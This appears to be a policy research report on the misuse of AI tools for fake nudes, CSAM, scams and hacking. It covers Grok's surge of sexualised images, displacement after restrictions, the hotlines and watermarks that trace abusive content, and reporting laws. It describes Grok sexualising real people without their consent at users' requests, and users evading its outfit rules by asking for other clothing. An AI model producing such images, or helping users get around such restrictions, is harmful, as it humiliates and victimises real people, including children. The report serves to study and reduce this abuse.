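A company of seven people, like Nomi, can't run a round-the-clock review team, but it can set strict penalties. Nomi suspended users for seven days when they repeatedly asked for sexual material about children, although a permanent ban would have taken no more work. Nomi told eSafety that it had since improved its detection of such material.

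Chub AI also lacked expertise. All of its models were versions that members of the public had altered and shared, and a company that uses such models may not know what went into their training. It had no error rates for its safety tools, so it couldn't tell how much they missed. Motive may also have played a part. Australian law restricted some of Chub AI's companions, and the company told users there, "Please use a VPN" (software that hides which country a person is in). It later withdrew from Australia.

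Developers usually advertise face-swap apps for jokes and costumes, but most of those in Apple's and Google's stores could also make fake nudes, according to research reported by Indicator. Eric Zeng of Georgetown University, one of the researchers, said that the underlying models were not designed to prevent this and that neither the developers nor the stores took the necessary precautions. Some apps refused at least some of the researchers' attempts, so small developers can evidently add safeguards that work part of the time.

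Being small doesn't excuse a company from checking for misuse, as fal and invideo AI showed with OpenAI's image classifier. But a small provider's safety depends greatly on what its owner wants, and users can seldom find out what that is. Some firms advertise their lack of safeguards. 10a Labs profiles a commercial service that offers 144 models, including mainstream ones from the large labs and others marketed as uncensored. The service commissioned one uncensored model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests.

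### The case for open release

Open models have large benefits unrelated to misuse. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, which addresses the privacy objection to monitoring more completely than any retention contract. Researchers can also study an open model's internal workings, which some safety research requires. The McGill audit, for example, relied on open models.

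Open models also make people less dependent on a few firms. A lab can change a hosted model, retire it or ban a customer, as has happened to many Claude users in China, but it can't take back a downloaded copy. Competition also lowers prices, including for criminals. AISI found that, at advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both models solved every time.

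Defenders of open release argue that critics should count only the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a user can get the same phishing email from a hosted chatbot or write it in five minutes, an open model that produces it adds almost no harm. This is the right standard, and it gives different answers for different harms.

For hacking, the added risk depends largely on how far open models trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI tracks this gap, mainly in *Open-weight models*, and so does AISI.

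| Estimate | What it covers | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on a home graphics card | Up to a year |

AISI sees the gap in hacking ability narrowing from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's average gap in general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, which suggests no such trend. Test scores may also understate the gap. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. The gap can widen when closed models improve sharply. According to Aspen Digital, British and American government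 testers found Kimi K3 better at hacking than the previous leading open model but well below the newest closed ones.

A delay of several months gives defenders only a little time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

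The delay matters much less for fake nudes. An image model from 2024 is good enough to humiliate a classmate and will stay available whatever developers do next, so a ban on new open models would do little to protect victims. New models may still add to the problem, though. Stable Diffusion had been available for two years when Flux came out in August 2024, and Hawkins and colleagues found a marked jump that month in the number of models imitating celebrities. By December, about 44% of the Flux add-ons they examined on Civitai imitated real people. Uploads had been growing before Flux, so it can't account for the whole increase, but its better pictures and easier customisation probably contributed.

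Judging each release only against the tools already available can also let the total risk keep rising. Each new open model can pass the test if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, and the increases add up because nobody can withdraw the earlier models. A developer could avoid this by comparing its model both with the best tools already available and with a fixed baseline, such as what an unskilled person could do with the tools of 2022.

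## Whether restrictions move misuse to other tools

If one provider turns someone away, they can try a nudify site or an open model, so stricter rules at one company may only send misuse elsewhere. This is called displacement. The clearest recent test is Grok, which posted millions of sexualised images on X around the start of 2026 before xAI restricted it. That case and the closure of several similar services suggest that restrictions prevent some misuse and displace some, but nobody has measured the proportions well.

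### What a refused user can do

If an image tool refuses to undress someone in a photograph, the user can give up, try the same tool again, go to another hosted service or run an open model. Each choice would leave different evidence.

| Choice | What it would look like in data | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | Misuse falls at the first provider and doesn't rise elsewhere | Misuse that moved out of sight |
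| Try again on the same service | Reworded requests and new accounts | Better detection of the usual attempts |
| Move to another hosted service | More visits and payments there soon after the change | Growth that had already begun |
| Move to an open model | More downloads, and more beginners asking for help on forums | Interest in a new and better model |

Giving up is especially hard to distinguish from moving to an open model, because use at home leaves no record with any provider.

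Which tool people choose depends partly on skill and cost. A nudify site needs only a photograph and may charge as little as $0.06 per image, according to research cited in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026). Running the image model SDXL at home takes a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, and the video model Wan 2.1 takes 24 GB, which many people don't have. Users also have to know that an alternative exists and find its results good enough. People who fear the police have a reason to run a model at home, but a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate quickly is unlikely to set one up.

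Restrictions can reduce the number of abusers without reducing the number of abusive images. Suppose 1,000 people each make two abusive images a month with a hosted tool. After the tool tightens its rules, suppose 500 stop, 200 get around the new rules, 200 switch to a nudify site and 100 learn to run an open model. If those 100 now make 12 images a month each, because running a model at home costs almost nothing, the total stays at 2,000 (400 + 400 + 1,200) with half as many abusers. Some producers are very active, such as one person who posted 780 items on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied for 41 days.

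### The Grok surge

In December 2025, xAI added image editing to Grok. Anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same conversation. It usually refused to produce full nudity but would put people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

*Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by CIR, a group that investigates online abuse, contrasts Grok with ChatGPT and Google's image tool Nano Banana. ChatGPT filters unsafe requests and Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content, and the analysis calls both "far less visibly abused at scale". However, people mostly use these two tools in private, so abuse would be harder to see. Indicator also warned that the problem wasn't confined to Grok, citing Wired's reporting on Google's and OpenAI's chatbots.

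Grok's connection to X probably mattered as much as the looser rule. An abuser once had to find a tool, upload a photograph, make the picture in private and then post it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that Grok combined these steps in one public exchange. Grok was also free at first.

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for *The New York Times* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They also estimated how many were sexual, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, whose count appeared in Bloomberg's *Musk’s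 Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

| Who made the estimate | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | Images Grok posted to X over 24 hours, 5–6 January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images posted on 1–7 January | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, 41% of the total |
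| CCDH | A random 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days, 65% of the total |

These figures work out at roughly 160,000, 200,000 and 270,000 sexualised images a day. They are fairly close, given that CCDH used the broadest definition, which included anyone in swimwear or underwear. CCDH may not be neutral about Musk, who sued it in 2023, but the newspaper reached a similar order of magnitude with its own method. Both used AI to classify the images, and the journalists checked a selection by hand.

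None of the three measured consent. Indicator noticed at the time that some of the images came from adult performers who asked Grok to undress their own pictures, so the totals overstate the number of non-consensual images by an unknown amount.

CCDH estimated the number of sexualised images of children at more than 23,000, based on 101 in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all of these images CSAM, but some sexualised images may not meet the legal definition.

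### What changed after the restrictions

X first limited Grok's image tool to paying users, around 9 January. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images. Critics objected that X was now charging for abuse. CIR saw one advantage in the change, because billing details make subscribers easier to identify and their accounts harder to replace.

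On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. It also blocked newly generated images of that kind in places where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Fontana and colleagues ran the best test of what happened later. Between 19 February and 27 March, they collected about two million public conversations with Grok, including 50,041 with a Grok-made image they could still check. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that Grok had sexualised a real person at a user's request in 1,526, or 3% of the 50,041. In 57 of those, the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

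The fall from at least 41% to 3% is probably too large for the different definitions to explain. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the images in another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. Even if all of those had been abusive, the share would have been under 6%. If Grok's public output had returned to its pre-surge level of about 35,000 images a day, 3% would be roughly 1,000 abusive images a day, compared with some 200,000 in early January.

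The restrictions may not explain the whole decline. Indicator had predicted in early January that the bikini requests would probably peter out as the trend passed. But the number of images fell significantly when X introduced the paywall, which suggests that the restriction caused at least part of the drop.

Users who remained seem to have adapted to the bikini rule by asking for other outfits. Only 5% of the confirmed cases involved swapping someone's clothes for swimwear, while 54% involved a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit. However, Fontana and colleagues counted only requests that Grok fulfilled, so they would have missed any bikini requests it refused.

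Nine of the 839 users responsible for the remaining abuse accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 cases. X could have prevented many of those images by suspending a few accounts, although their owners could then have opened new ones.

Public posts also don't show what people did in private. When X restricted Grok's replies, the separate Grok website still let people undress someone in a photograph without logging in, which CIR's staff confirmed using a colleague's childhood photo. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) reported xAI's statement that the 14 January limits covered all Grok users. But a week later, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cited reports that the standalone app still undressed real people. Some users may therefore have moved from Grok on X to Grok's own app or website, which counts of X posts can't detect.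 xAI's reports to NCMEC cover some private use, but xAI changed what it included in them that month, so they don't show a reliable trend either.

### How regulators responded

Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and California's attorney general opened an investigation, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*. Musk called the attempt to stop such images an "excuse for censorship", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026). xAI still tightened its rules that week, so the pressure probably had some effect.

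Formal decisions have taken much longer. The British regulator Ofcom opened a case against X on 12 January. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) shows that by 14 October, the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued even a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The UK's data protection regulator began its own investigation, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS.

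In February, Ofcom concluded that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction*. CIR had already noted that British law seemed to cover Grok's images on X but not those made on Grok's own website. If Ofcom can act only against the public version on X, it may push abuse towards the private version on the website, where victims are less likely to find out about it.

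The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports and rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item" in one of them. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026, in the week an EU ban on nudify tools took effect. In Canada, no regulator had the power to examine the case, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's policy brief *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*.

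### New misuse or old misuse in a new place

The surge could have come from people who already used nudify sites and switched to Grok because it was free. Oh's comparison doesn't rule this out. The other top sites together averaged only 79 similar images an hour, according to TechSpot, but outsiders can count only publicly displayed images, and nudify sites usually deliver theirs privately.

Traffic figures suggest that the private market was much larger. In October 2025, the ten nudify sites that Indicator tracks had about 3 million visits every nine days. At one image per visit, they would have made more sexual images in nine days than the 1.8 million that the newspaper attributed to Grok. So switching could, in principle, account for much of the surge.

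If misuse moved between tools, visits to nudify sites should have dropped sharply in early January and recovered after the restrictions. The available counts can't show whether this happened. Traffic to Indicator's ten sites rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025, so they weren't already losing users. ISD's March 2026 count can't be compared with Indicator's because it covers a broader list of sites.

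People's behaviour suggests that much of the misuse was new. It took off after a celebrity's joke, and more than half of the requests CIR collected in one hour on 7 January used similar or repeated wording. Copying is what one would expect in a craze, although CIR's keyword search also favoured repetition. Many people also mocked men with requests to make them fat or dress them as clowns, and a private nudify site is of little use for humiliating someone in front of their followers.

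Grok therefore probably drew in many people who would never have looked for a nudify site, along with some who already used one. No one can yet say how large either group is.

### What happened after other closures

The most careful study of displacement in this field is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). It examined what happened on three other forums after MrDeepfakes, a large site for sharing fake sexual videos, closed on 5 May 2025. The closure came a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images.

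The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the closure and the new law. For each forum, they combined sections devoted to ordinary pornography so that the combination closely tracked the section for fakes before the closure, then used its later path as the estimate. On one forum, the section for fakes received an average of 737 more posts a week than this estimate, and 111 more newly active contributors. A section for AI-generated images on the second forum gained 103 posts a week, and a 4chan board for sexual requests gained about 3,300.

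This is good evidence that fake pornography as a whole did not decline, but weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes' users moved. Activity on the first forum began to climb in mid-March, weeks before the closure, and 4chan had been offline for part of April. AI tools were also improving quickly, which would have increased AI-made images but not the ordinary pornography used for comparison. In the 23 weeks after the closure, the first forum's extra contributors add up to about 2,600, while MrDeepfakes only ever had 1,880 contributors. Some of the 2,600 may be people counted twice or former viewers who started posting, but many probably had no connection with the closure.

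Deleting models from the main download sites has had mixed effects. Civitai removed models of real people in May 2025. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) found that 4chan users mentioned models and other tools more often in July and August, and suggest that some of the sharing had moved there. Their data start on 9 June, so they have no baseline from before the removal. The removal did make abuse harder for one user they quote, who complained that he couldn't find the models he wanted and that people now had to make private models of celebrities.

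Many deleted models survive. Cui and colleagues traced more than 1,400 explicit models that 4chan users had linked to, nearly all stored in a single archive. Of those in the archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once. This figure doesn't show what share of deleted models survive, because people have no reason to link to a model they can no longer download.

Moving from one nudify app to another seems easiest. When an app on Telegram disappeared in October 2025, a Reddit user asked what had happened, and another user replied with a link to a competitor. Medeiros and colleagues found that 27% of the people who promoted such apps on Reddit advertised more than one. Closing a single app may achieve little, because its customers can switch to another without learning new skills.

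### Which tools abusers choose

Running a model at home takes more effort, and many people who want fake images don't do it. On the 4chan threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied, users posted 17,702 requests for someone else to make an image, and the researchers' software found image replies to only 62 of them. The software misses some replies, so the true number is probably higher, but most of these people still seem not to have received the image they asked for.

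Some users do learn to make fake images. Of 172 named users who posted them, 71 had at first only chatted or made requests. Of those 71, 40 had been in contact with people who share guides and answer technical questions. This contact may have helped them start, or users who were already determined may have sought it out.

Users' comments about their tools vary by group. On the dark web forums that the IWF monitors, members are warned against using hosted services such as Grok. On 4chan in the second half of 2025, Grok made up 13% of the mentions of AI models and Stable Diffusion 12%, so both kinds of tool had a following there. Mentions can include complaints and jokes, so they are only a rough guide to use.

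Cui and colleagues analyzed images and videos from another 4chan board from late January to early March 2026, just after Grok was restricted. Detection software attributed 42% of the fully AI-generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 67% of the videos to Alibaba's Wan. Abusers on that board therefore relied mainly on open models, but without figures from December, nobody can tell whether any of them switched to those models because of Grok's restrictions.

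There is even less evidence about whether banned users move to other tools. The Tumbler Ridge shooter returned to the same service with a second account. Some propaganda groups use several companies' models, but they may do so from the start because each model suits a different task. To show that a ban drove someone to a competitor, two companies would have to match their records, as Lantern's members can in child exploitation cases.

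### Whether restriction is pointless

The craze, the copied requests and the public mockery all suggest that Grok's looser rules created a good deal of new abuse, rather than just moving existing abuse to X. That weakens the argument that restriction is futile, which depends on all these tools being interchangeable. If making a tool easier to abuse brings in new abusers, making it harder again should deter some of them, though probably not all, since they now know what such tools can do.

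Research on other illegal markets seems, at first, to give more support to the futility argument. After Congress passed two laws against sex trafficking in 2018, two large sex advertising sites closed. Zeng, Danaher and Smith, whom Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite, found that within months advertisements had increased and more people were visiting offshore sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro see similar patterns after the closure of extremist sites, darknet markets and services for cybercriminals.

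These comparisons fit a nudify company better than its casual users. People who advertise sex or sell drugs online depend on the income, so they have a strong reason to rebuild when a site closes. A man who typed one sentence under a stranger's photograph has much less reason to spend an evening installing software. The comparisons fit better for the small group of users who make hundreds of images or earn money from them.

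A more serious objection is that restrictions may drive the most dangerous people to run AI tools on their own computers, where no company can report them. This is a reason for companies to record and report serious attempts as well as refuse them, but it doesn't justify fulfilling the requests, because the victim suffers even if the police later identify the culprit.

Restricting Grok did not end the misuse of Grok itself. People were still using it to sexualise others in public two months later, and xAI had left its app and website open when it first restricted the tool on X. If a company reports a 90% fall in abuse on one product, that figure does not show whether abuse fell overall.

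### What a convincing study would need

A study could measure displacement directly as a ratio:

**displacement = extra misuse elsewhere ÷ misuse prevented at the restricted tool**

Displacement is the increase in misuse on other tools divided by the decrease on the restricted service, with both changes measured against what would have happened without the restriction. If a new rule cut abusive images on one service by 100,000 a month and other tools produced 30,000 more than expected, displacement would be 30% and the net reduction 70,000. Displacement above 100% would mean that the rule had increased the total number of abusive images.

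Researchers would need records from several months before a restriction began, using one definition of abuse for every tool. They would also need a comparison group that the restriction didn't affect, which is possible when it applies in only one country. When a British nudify company blocked Australians in September 2025, for example, researchers could have compared Australian and New Zealand visits to its competitors. If Australian visits rose by about as much as the company had lost, most of its Australian customers had switched. Some Australians would have hidden their location to keep using the blocked sites, so the study would also have to estimate how many did.

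Private use is the hardest to measure. X and xAI could check whether accounts that Grok refused on X later made similar requests in the Grok app, and a regulator with the power to demand records could require them to do so. Researchers could track moves to other companies' websites through a panel of volunteers who share their browsing history, although few abusers would volunteer. No log will show what people do with open models at home, so researchers would have to survey possible victims, such as pupils at a large sample of schools, before and after a restriction, and ask whether anyone had made a fake sexual image of them.

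## Who finds harmful content after it leaves the tool

If an AI provider doesn't notice misuse, or notices it and tells nobody, other people may still discover the content or its effects. A pupil might recognise her own face in a fake picture, or a bank might notice a teenager paying a blackmailer. These people can often limit the damage, but they seldom know who made the content or with which tool.

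### What each finder has to work with

| Who | What they can see | What they usually lack | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | The post and the account behind it | The prompt, the tool, and the maker if someone else posted it | Delete the post, close the account, report it |
| Web host | The files and the customer who rents the server | A reason to look, until someone complains | Take the file or site offline |
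| Hotline | The content and its web address | The prompt and the account holder's identity | Judge whether it is illegal, ask for its removal, add it to shared lists |
| School | The pupils involved and often how a picture spread | The tool, unless a pupil names it | Support the victim, discipline pupils, call the police |
| Victim | Her own face, and perhaps the original photograph | The person behind an anonymous account, and copies elsewhere | Report it and ask for its removal |
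| Bank or payment company | Who paid whom, when and how much | The content | Block payments, close accounts, alert the authorities |
| Security firm | The malware or scam message, and the servers it uses | The prompt and the model | Block it and warn others |
| Police | Evidence from everyone above, and devices they seize | The suspect's name, until a company supplies it | Demand records, search homes, make arrests |

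The police are the only ones in the table who can usually force someone to hand over a prompt. They can ask a court to order a company to produce it if the tool ran on the company's servers and the company kept the prompt. If the model ran at home, the prompt may exist only on the suspect's computer.

Schools often have local knowledge that moderators lack. The IWF's 2026 report on AI-generated CSAM describes a Romanian pupil who used AI to "undress" 11 classmates, all of whom had some connection with him. A teacher might have guessed a suspect from the list of victims. But no single school could have understood what happened in South Korea in 2024, when networks on the messaging app Telegram circulated thousands of fake images from more than 200 schools, universities and the military. More than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers.

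Web hosts can act quickly, but the IWF's *Geographic Insights* notes that many have little idea how customers misuse their services. It also notes that removal is faster when the IWF can reach the right person at the company.

Without seeing any images, a bank may be able to help stop financial sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim pays. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of it a day in 2025. A bank that sees several teenagers send money to the same stranger can block the payments, whether the images are real or fake.

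### One image, from discovery to investigation

Suppose the man in the earlier example uses a model on his own computer to make the picture of the fifteen-year-old, then posts it on a public forum from an anonymous account. The girl lives in Britain.

The forum uses hash matching but has no classifier, so it misses the new picture. Two days later, a classmate sees the picture and sends the girl a link.

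A girl under 18 can report a fake sexual picture of herself through Report Remove, a service that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs with the helpline Childline. An IWF analyst then decides whether the picture is illegal. Her age matters more to that decision than whether the picture is fake. Analysts often can't tell an older teenager from an adult, so they frequently ask for proof of age. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that UK law treats an AI-generated abuse image as a photograph if it is realistic enough to pass for one.

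The analyst confirms that the picture is illegal. The IWF adds the page to a list of web addresses that companies can block, adds the picture's hash to another list, and works to get the picture taken down. Childline supports the girl.

Even after the picture is removed, the police need the forum's records to identify the man. Those records may include the IP address he used, which his internet company can match to a household. A search of his computer may then turn up the girl's original photograph, the model and pictures of other victims. The investigation can fail if the forum keeps no records, the man hid his IP address, or the account belongs to someone who only reposted the picture.

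The investigation can also fail because of the law. In February 2025, the EU police agency Europol supported an operation in 19 countries against a group that shared fully AI-generated CSAM. Police identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests. According to the IWF, Europol said the lack of national laws on such material had made the work exceptionally difficult. Defendants caught with genuine abuse photographs can now also claim that the images are AI-generated.

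### Why a new image has no match

Hash matching works well on old material because the same files circulate for years, so a single entry on the hash list can stop many copies. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which only 13.9 million were unique. Pictures of one abused child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

Someone has to find and assess a picture before it goes on the list. At NCMEC, analysts review each file at least three times. This is necessary because one wrong entry would produce false alarms at every company that uses the list. At the end of 2025, 78 companies were using NCMEC's list of more than 12.1 million hashes. That is less than 4% of the companies registered to report to NCMEC, though some of the others may use other lists.

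AI makes the delay more harmful because it can turn one photograph into any number of different pictures. Suppose the man makes 100 pictures of the girl in different poses, and the hotline finds and lists one of them. Perceptual matching will catch later uploads of that picture, but the other 99 will pass. A site that checks only new uploads will also miss copies of the listed picture that it already stores, unless it scans its files again.

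### Removal notices and requests from victims

NCMEC also asks companies to remove content. In 2025 it sent more than 172,000 notices, and companies took an average of 2.6 days to remove images and videos. The notices cover all kinds of CSAM, images that exploit identified victims but may be legal, and predatory comments about those victims. NCMEC keeps sending notices until the company deals with the content.

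An average of 2.6 days is fast for an international system that relies heavily on cooperation, but it is a long time for a picture to be going round a school. The average does not measure how long the picture was online before anyone told NCMEC. It also presumably leaves out content that stayed up, because NCMEC publishes a separate list of notices that did not lead to removal.

People can also act before an image spreads. NCMEC's free service Take It Down is for anyone who fears that a nude or sexual picture of them from before they turned 18 is online. It makes a hash of the picture on the person's own device, so they don't have to send the picture to NCMEC, and participating platforms can search for matches. In 2025, the service received more than 130,000 submissions about more than 273,000 images and videos. NCMEC doesn't say how many of these the platforms found or removed. The service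 is of little use to a girl who has only heard that a fake exists, because she needs the file to make the hash.

More children in Britain are reporting fake sexual images through Report Remove. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cites 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. IWF analysts confirmed that 221 of the 2025 reports involved CSAM. They had confirmed 268 of the 2026 reports by the end of June, according to ESCB, an English child-safeguarding board.

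These figures include pictures edited without AI, and children can't always tell how a picture was made. More children are also using the service for every kind of image. It received 1,894 submissions in 2025, at least 50% more than the year before, so part of the rise in reported fakes may come from greater awareness.

Most victims probably never contact a hotline. The IWF cites a study by UNICEF, Interpol and the children's rights network ECPAT, which found that people had turned images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes within a year. That number is presumably extrapolated from a survey, and many of the pictures may not meet a legal definition of CSAM. Still, it is more than 600 times the number of submissions Report Remove received about images of all kinds in 2025.

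### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is one of the few hotlines allowed to search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as well as respond to reports. Its figures are the best regular count of AI-generated CSAM that has reached the internet, but they are easy to misread.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | Not given |
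| AI-generated images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not given |

The newest figure appeared in news reports in October. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026), a bdnews24 article, reported that the total for the first half of 2026 was 40% higher than the total for all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the 2025 total as 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 in the IWF's annual data. With the IWF's annual figure, the increase would be 38%.

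The comparison with 2025 uses a low year for still images. The IWF counted 15,036 AI-generated images and videos over 2024 and 2025. Of these, 8,029 were from 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose sharply. IWF analysts thought that people making this material might have moved from pictures to video. Even compared with 2024, the pace in early 2026 was nearly double. Without a video count for 2026, nobody can tell whether makers went back to still images or produced more of both.

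A few large collections can also change the total. Reports rose by 154% from 2024 to 2025, but the number of AI-generated items rose by 15%, because the average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The IWF (2026) draws on its own searches and on reports from the public, companies, police and other hotlines. It warns that its findings don't measure how common such material is worldwide.

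AI-generated material made up 1% of the criminal images the IWF recorded in 2025 and about 5% of the videos. Both shares are probably too low, because analysts record something as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates that it is. They used to notice an airbrushed look, but many newer images are grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs. As models improve, the IWF could therefore mistake more AI-generated images for photographs, and its AI total could fall even if people were making more.

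Members of the public made 78% of reports of AI-generated CSAM over six months, according to an IWF count from early 2025 at the latest, reported by the news site DIGIT. Nearly all the material was on the open web. Servers in Russia held 36% of it, those in the United States 22%, Japan 11% and the Netherlands 8%. These figures cover only material that has been found.

The pattern for CSAM in general looks quite different. In 2025, the IWF traced 63% of 310,437 web addresses to servers in the EU, including 87,959 in Bulgaria, which wasn't among the four leading countries in the older AI count. A server's location shows who can remove an image, but not where its maker lives or which tool they used. The IWF's totals don't separate images by tool, so they can't show whether one provider's restrictions work better than another's.

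Many other countries have much less information. Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) reports that the child-safety institute Childlight found data collection gaps in 103 countries and territories.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

A picture is easier to trace if it carries a mark from the tool that made it. Providers use two main kinds. One is signed metadata, a record attached to the file that identifies the tool and has a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. OpenAI adds these records to ChatGPT's images under an industry standard called C2PA. The other is a hidden watermark, a pattern of tiny pixel changes that people can't see but software can detect. Google adds its watermark, SynthID, to the pictures its image models produce.

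| What happens to the picture | Signed metadata | Hidden watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the original file | Survives | Survives |
| A website strips metadata on upload | Lost | Usually survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Often survives |
| Someone resizes or compresses it | Often lost | Usually survives |
| Someone redraws it with another AI model | Lost | Often lost |

Watermarks are more durable, but a hotline needs the right detector for each company's mark. Suppose 30% of the AI-generated images a hotline receives came from tools that add a watermark, the mark survived in 60% of those, and the hotline has detectors for half of the tools. It could trace only 9% of the images (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5). When it found no mark, as with the other 91%, it could infer very little about where an image came from or whether it was a photograph.

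This system largely fails to cover open models because the person who runs the model also controls what happens to its output. The original code for Stable Diffusion added an invisible watermark in a separate step, which a user could delete. A developer can try to build the watermark into the model's weights instead, but a user may still be able to remove it with further training. Because experienced offenders prefer open models, the material that most worries the police is the least likely to carry a watermark.

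An image from an open model sometimes carries more information than one from a chatbot. The IWF says that metadata can reveal which model, software and add-on files someone used. Investigators may therefore learn how an offender made an image, though careful offenders remove the metadata. In other cases, analysts know that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the scene never took place.

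Even a watermark that survives normally identifies the tool, not the user. The police would still have to ask the provider who made the picture, and the provider could answer only if it had kept suitable records. A watermark could include a code identifying the user's account, which would help protect children by making tracing much easier. But it would also seriously risk free speech, because the provider could trace harmless pictures, such as an anonymous cartoon of a president.

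### Fraud, malware and other text

Text is harder to trace than pictures. A scam email loses any metadata when someone copies it into a message, and the same words could have come from ChatGPT, an open model or a person. Some providers can watermark text by slightly favouring certain words as the model writes, as Google has done with Gemini. But the pattern is hard to detect in a short message and weakens when someone paraphrases or translates the text.

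Hash lists don't help much with scam emails either, because a scammer can have a model write a different one for every target. Most of the sentences in those emails would also be innocent in another context. "Please use the new account details below" appears in both fraudulent and genuine invoices. Malware is somewhat easier to detect, since a security firm can list the fingerprint of a harmful file, but small changes to the code produce a new fingerprint. Firms therefore also look for harmful behavior, such as encrypting every document on a computer.

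A bank can block a transfer to a known scammer, and a security firm can block a malicious server, without knowing whether AI was used. The AI provider needs that information much more, because it can't close an account or fix a safeguard if nobody tells it that its model was involved.

Whoever finds harmful text can sometimes send it to the provider whose model probably wrote it, and the provider can search its records for the text. OpenAI traced the Burke Institute campaign in a similar way, from social media posts back to ChatGPT accounts. If the operators had run a model on their own computers, investigators could have traced the posts only to the social media accounts.

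## What the law requires of different providers

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what misuse to report, apart from known CSAM, which US law requires them to report. Newer laws add reporting duties, some with deadlines as short as 24 hours. The shortest deadlines apply mainly to catastrophes involving very powerful models, so fake nudes, scams and threats would rarely trigger them.

### Seven laws compared

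The California entries in the table below come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI legislation. The New York entries come from a summary by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Canadian entries come from the original text of Bill C-34, the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026). Three of the laws measure a model's power by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The threshold is 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in California and New York, and a tenth of that in the EU.

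| Law and status | Who is covered | What triggers a duty | Whom the provider must tell, and when | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models; in force since August 2025 | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A serious incident, such as a death or disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | No individual incident reports |
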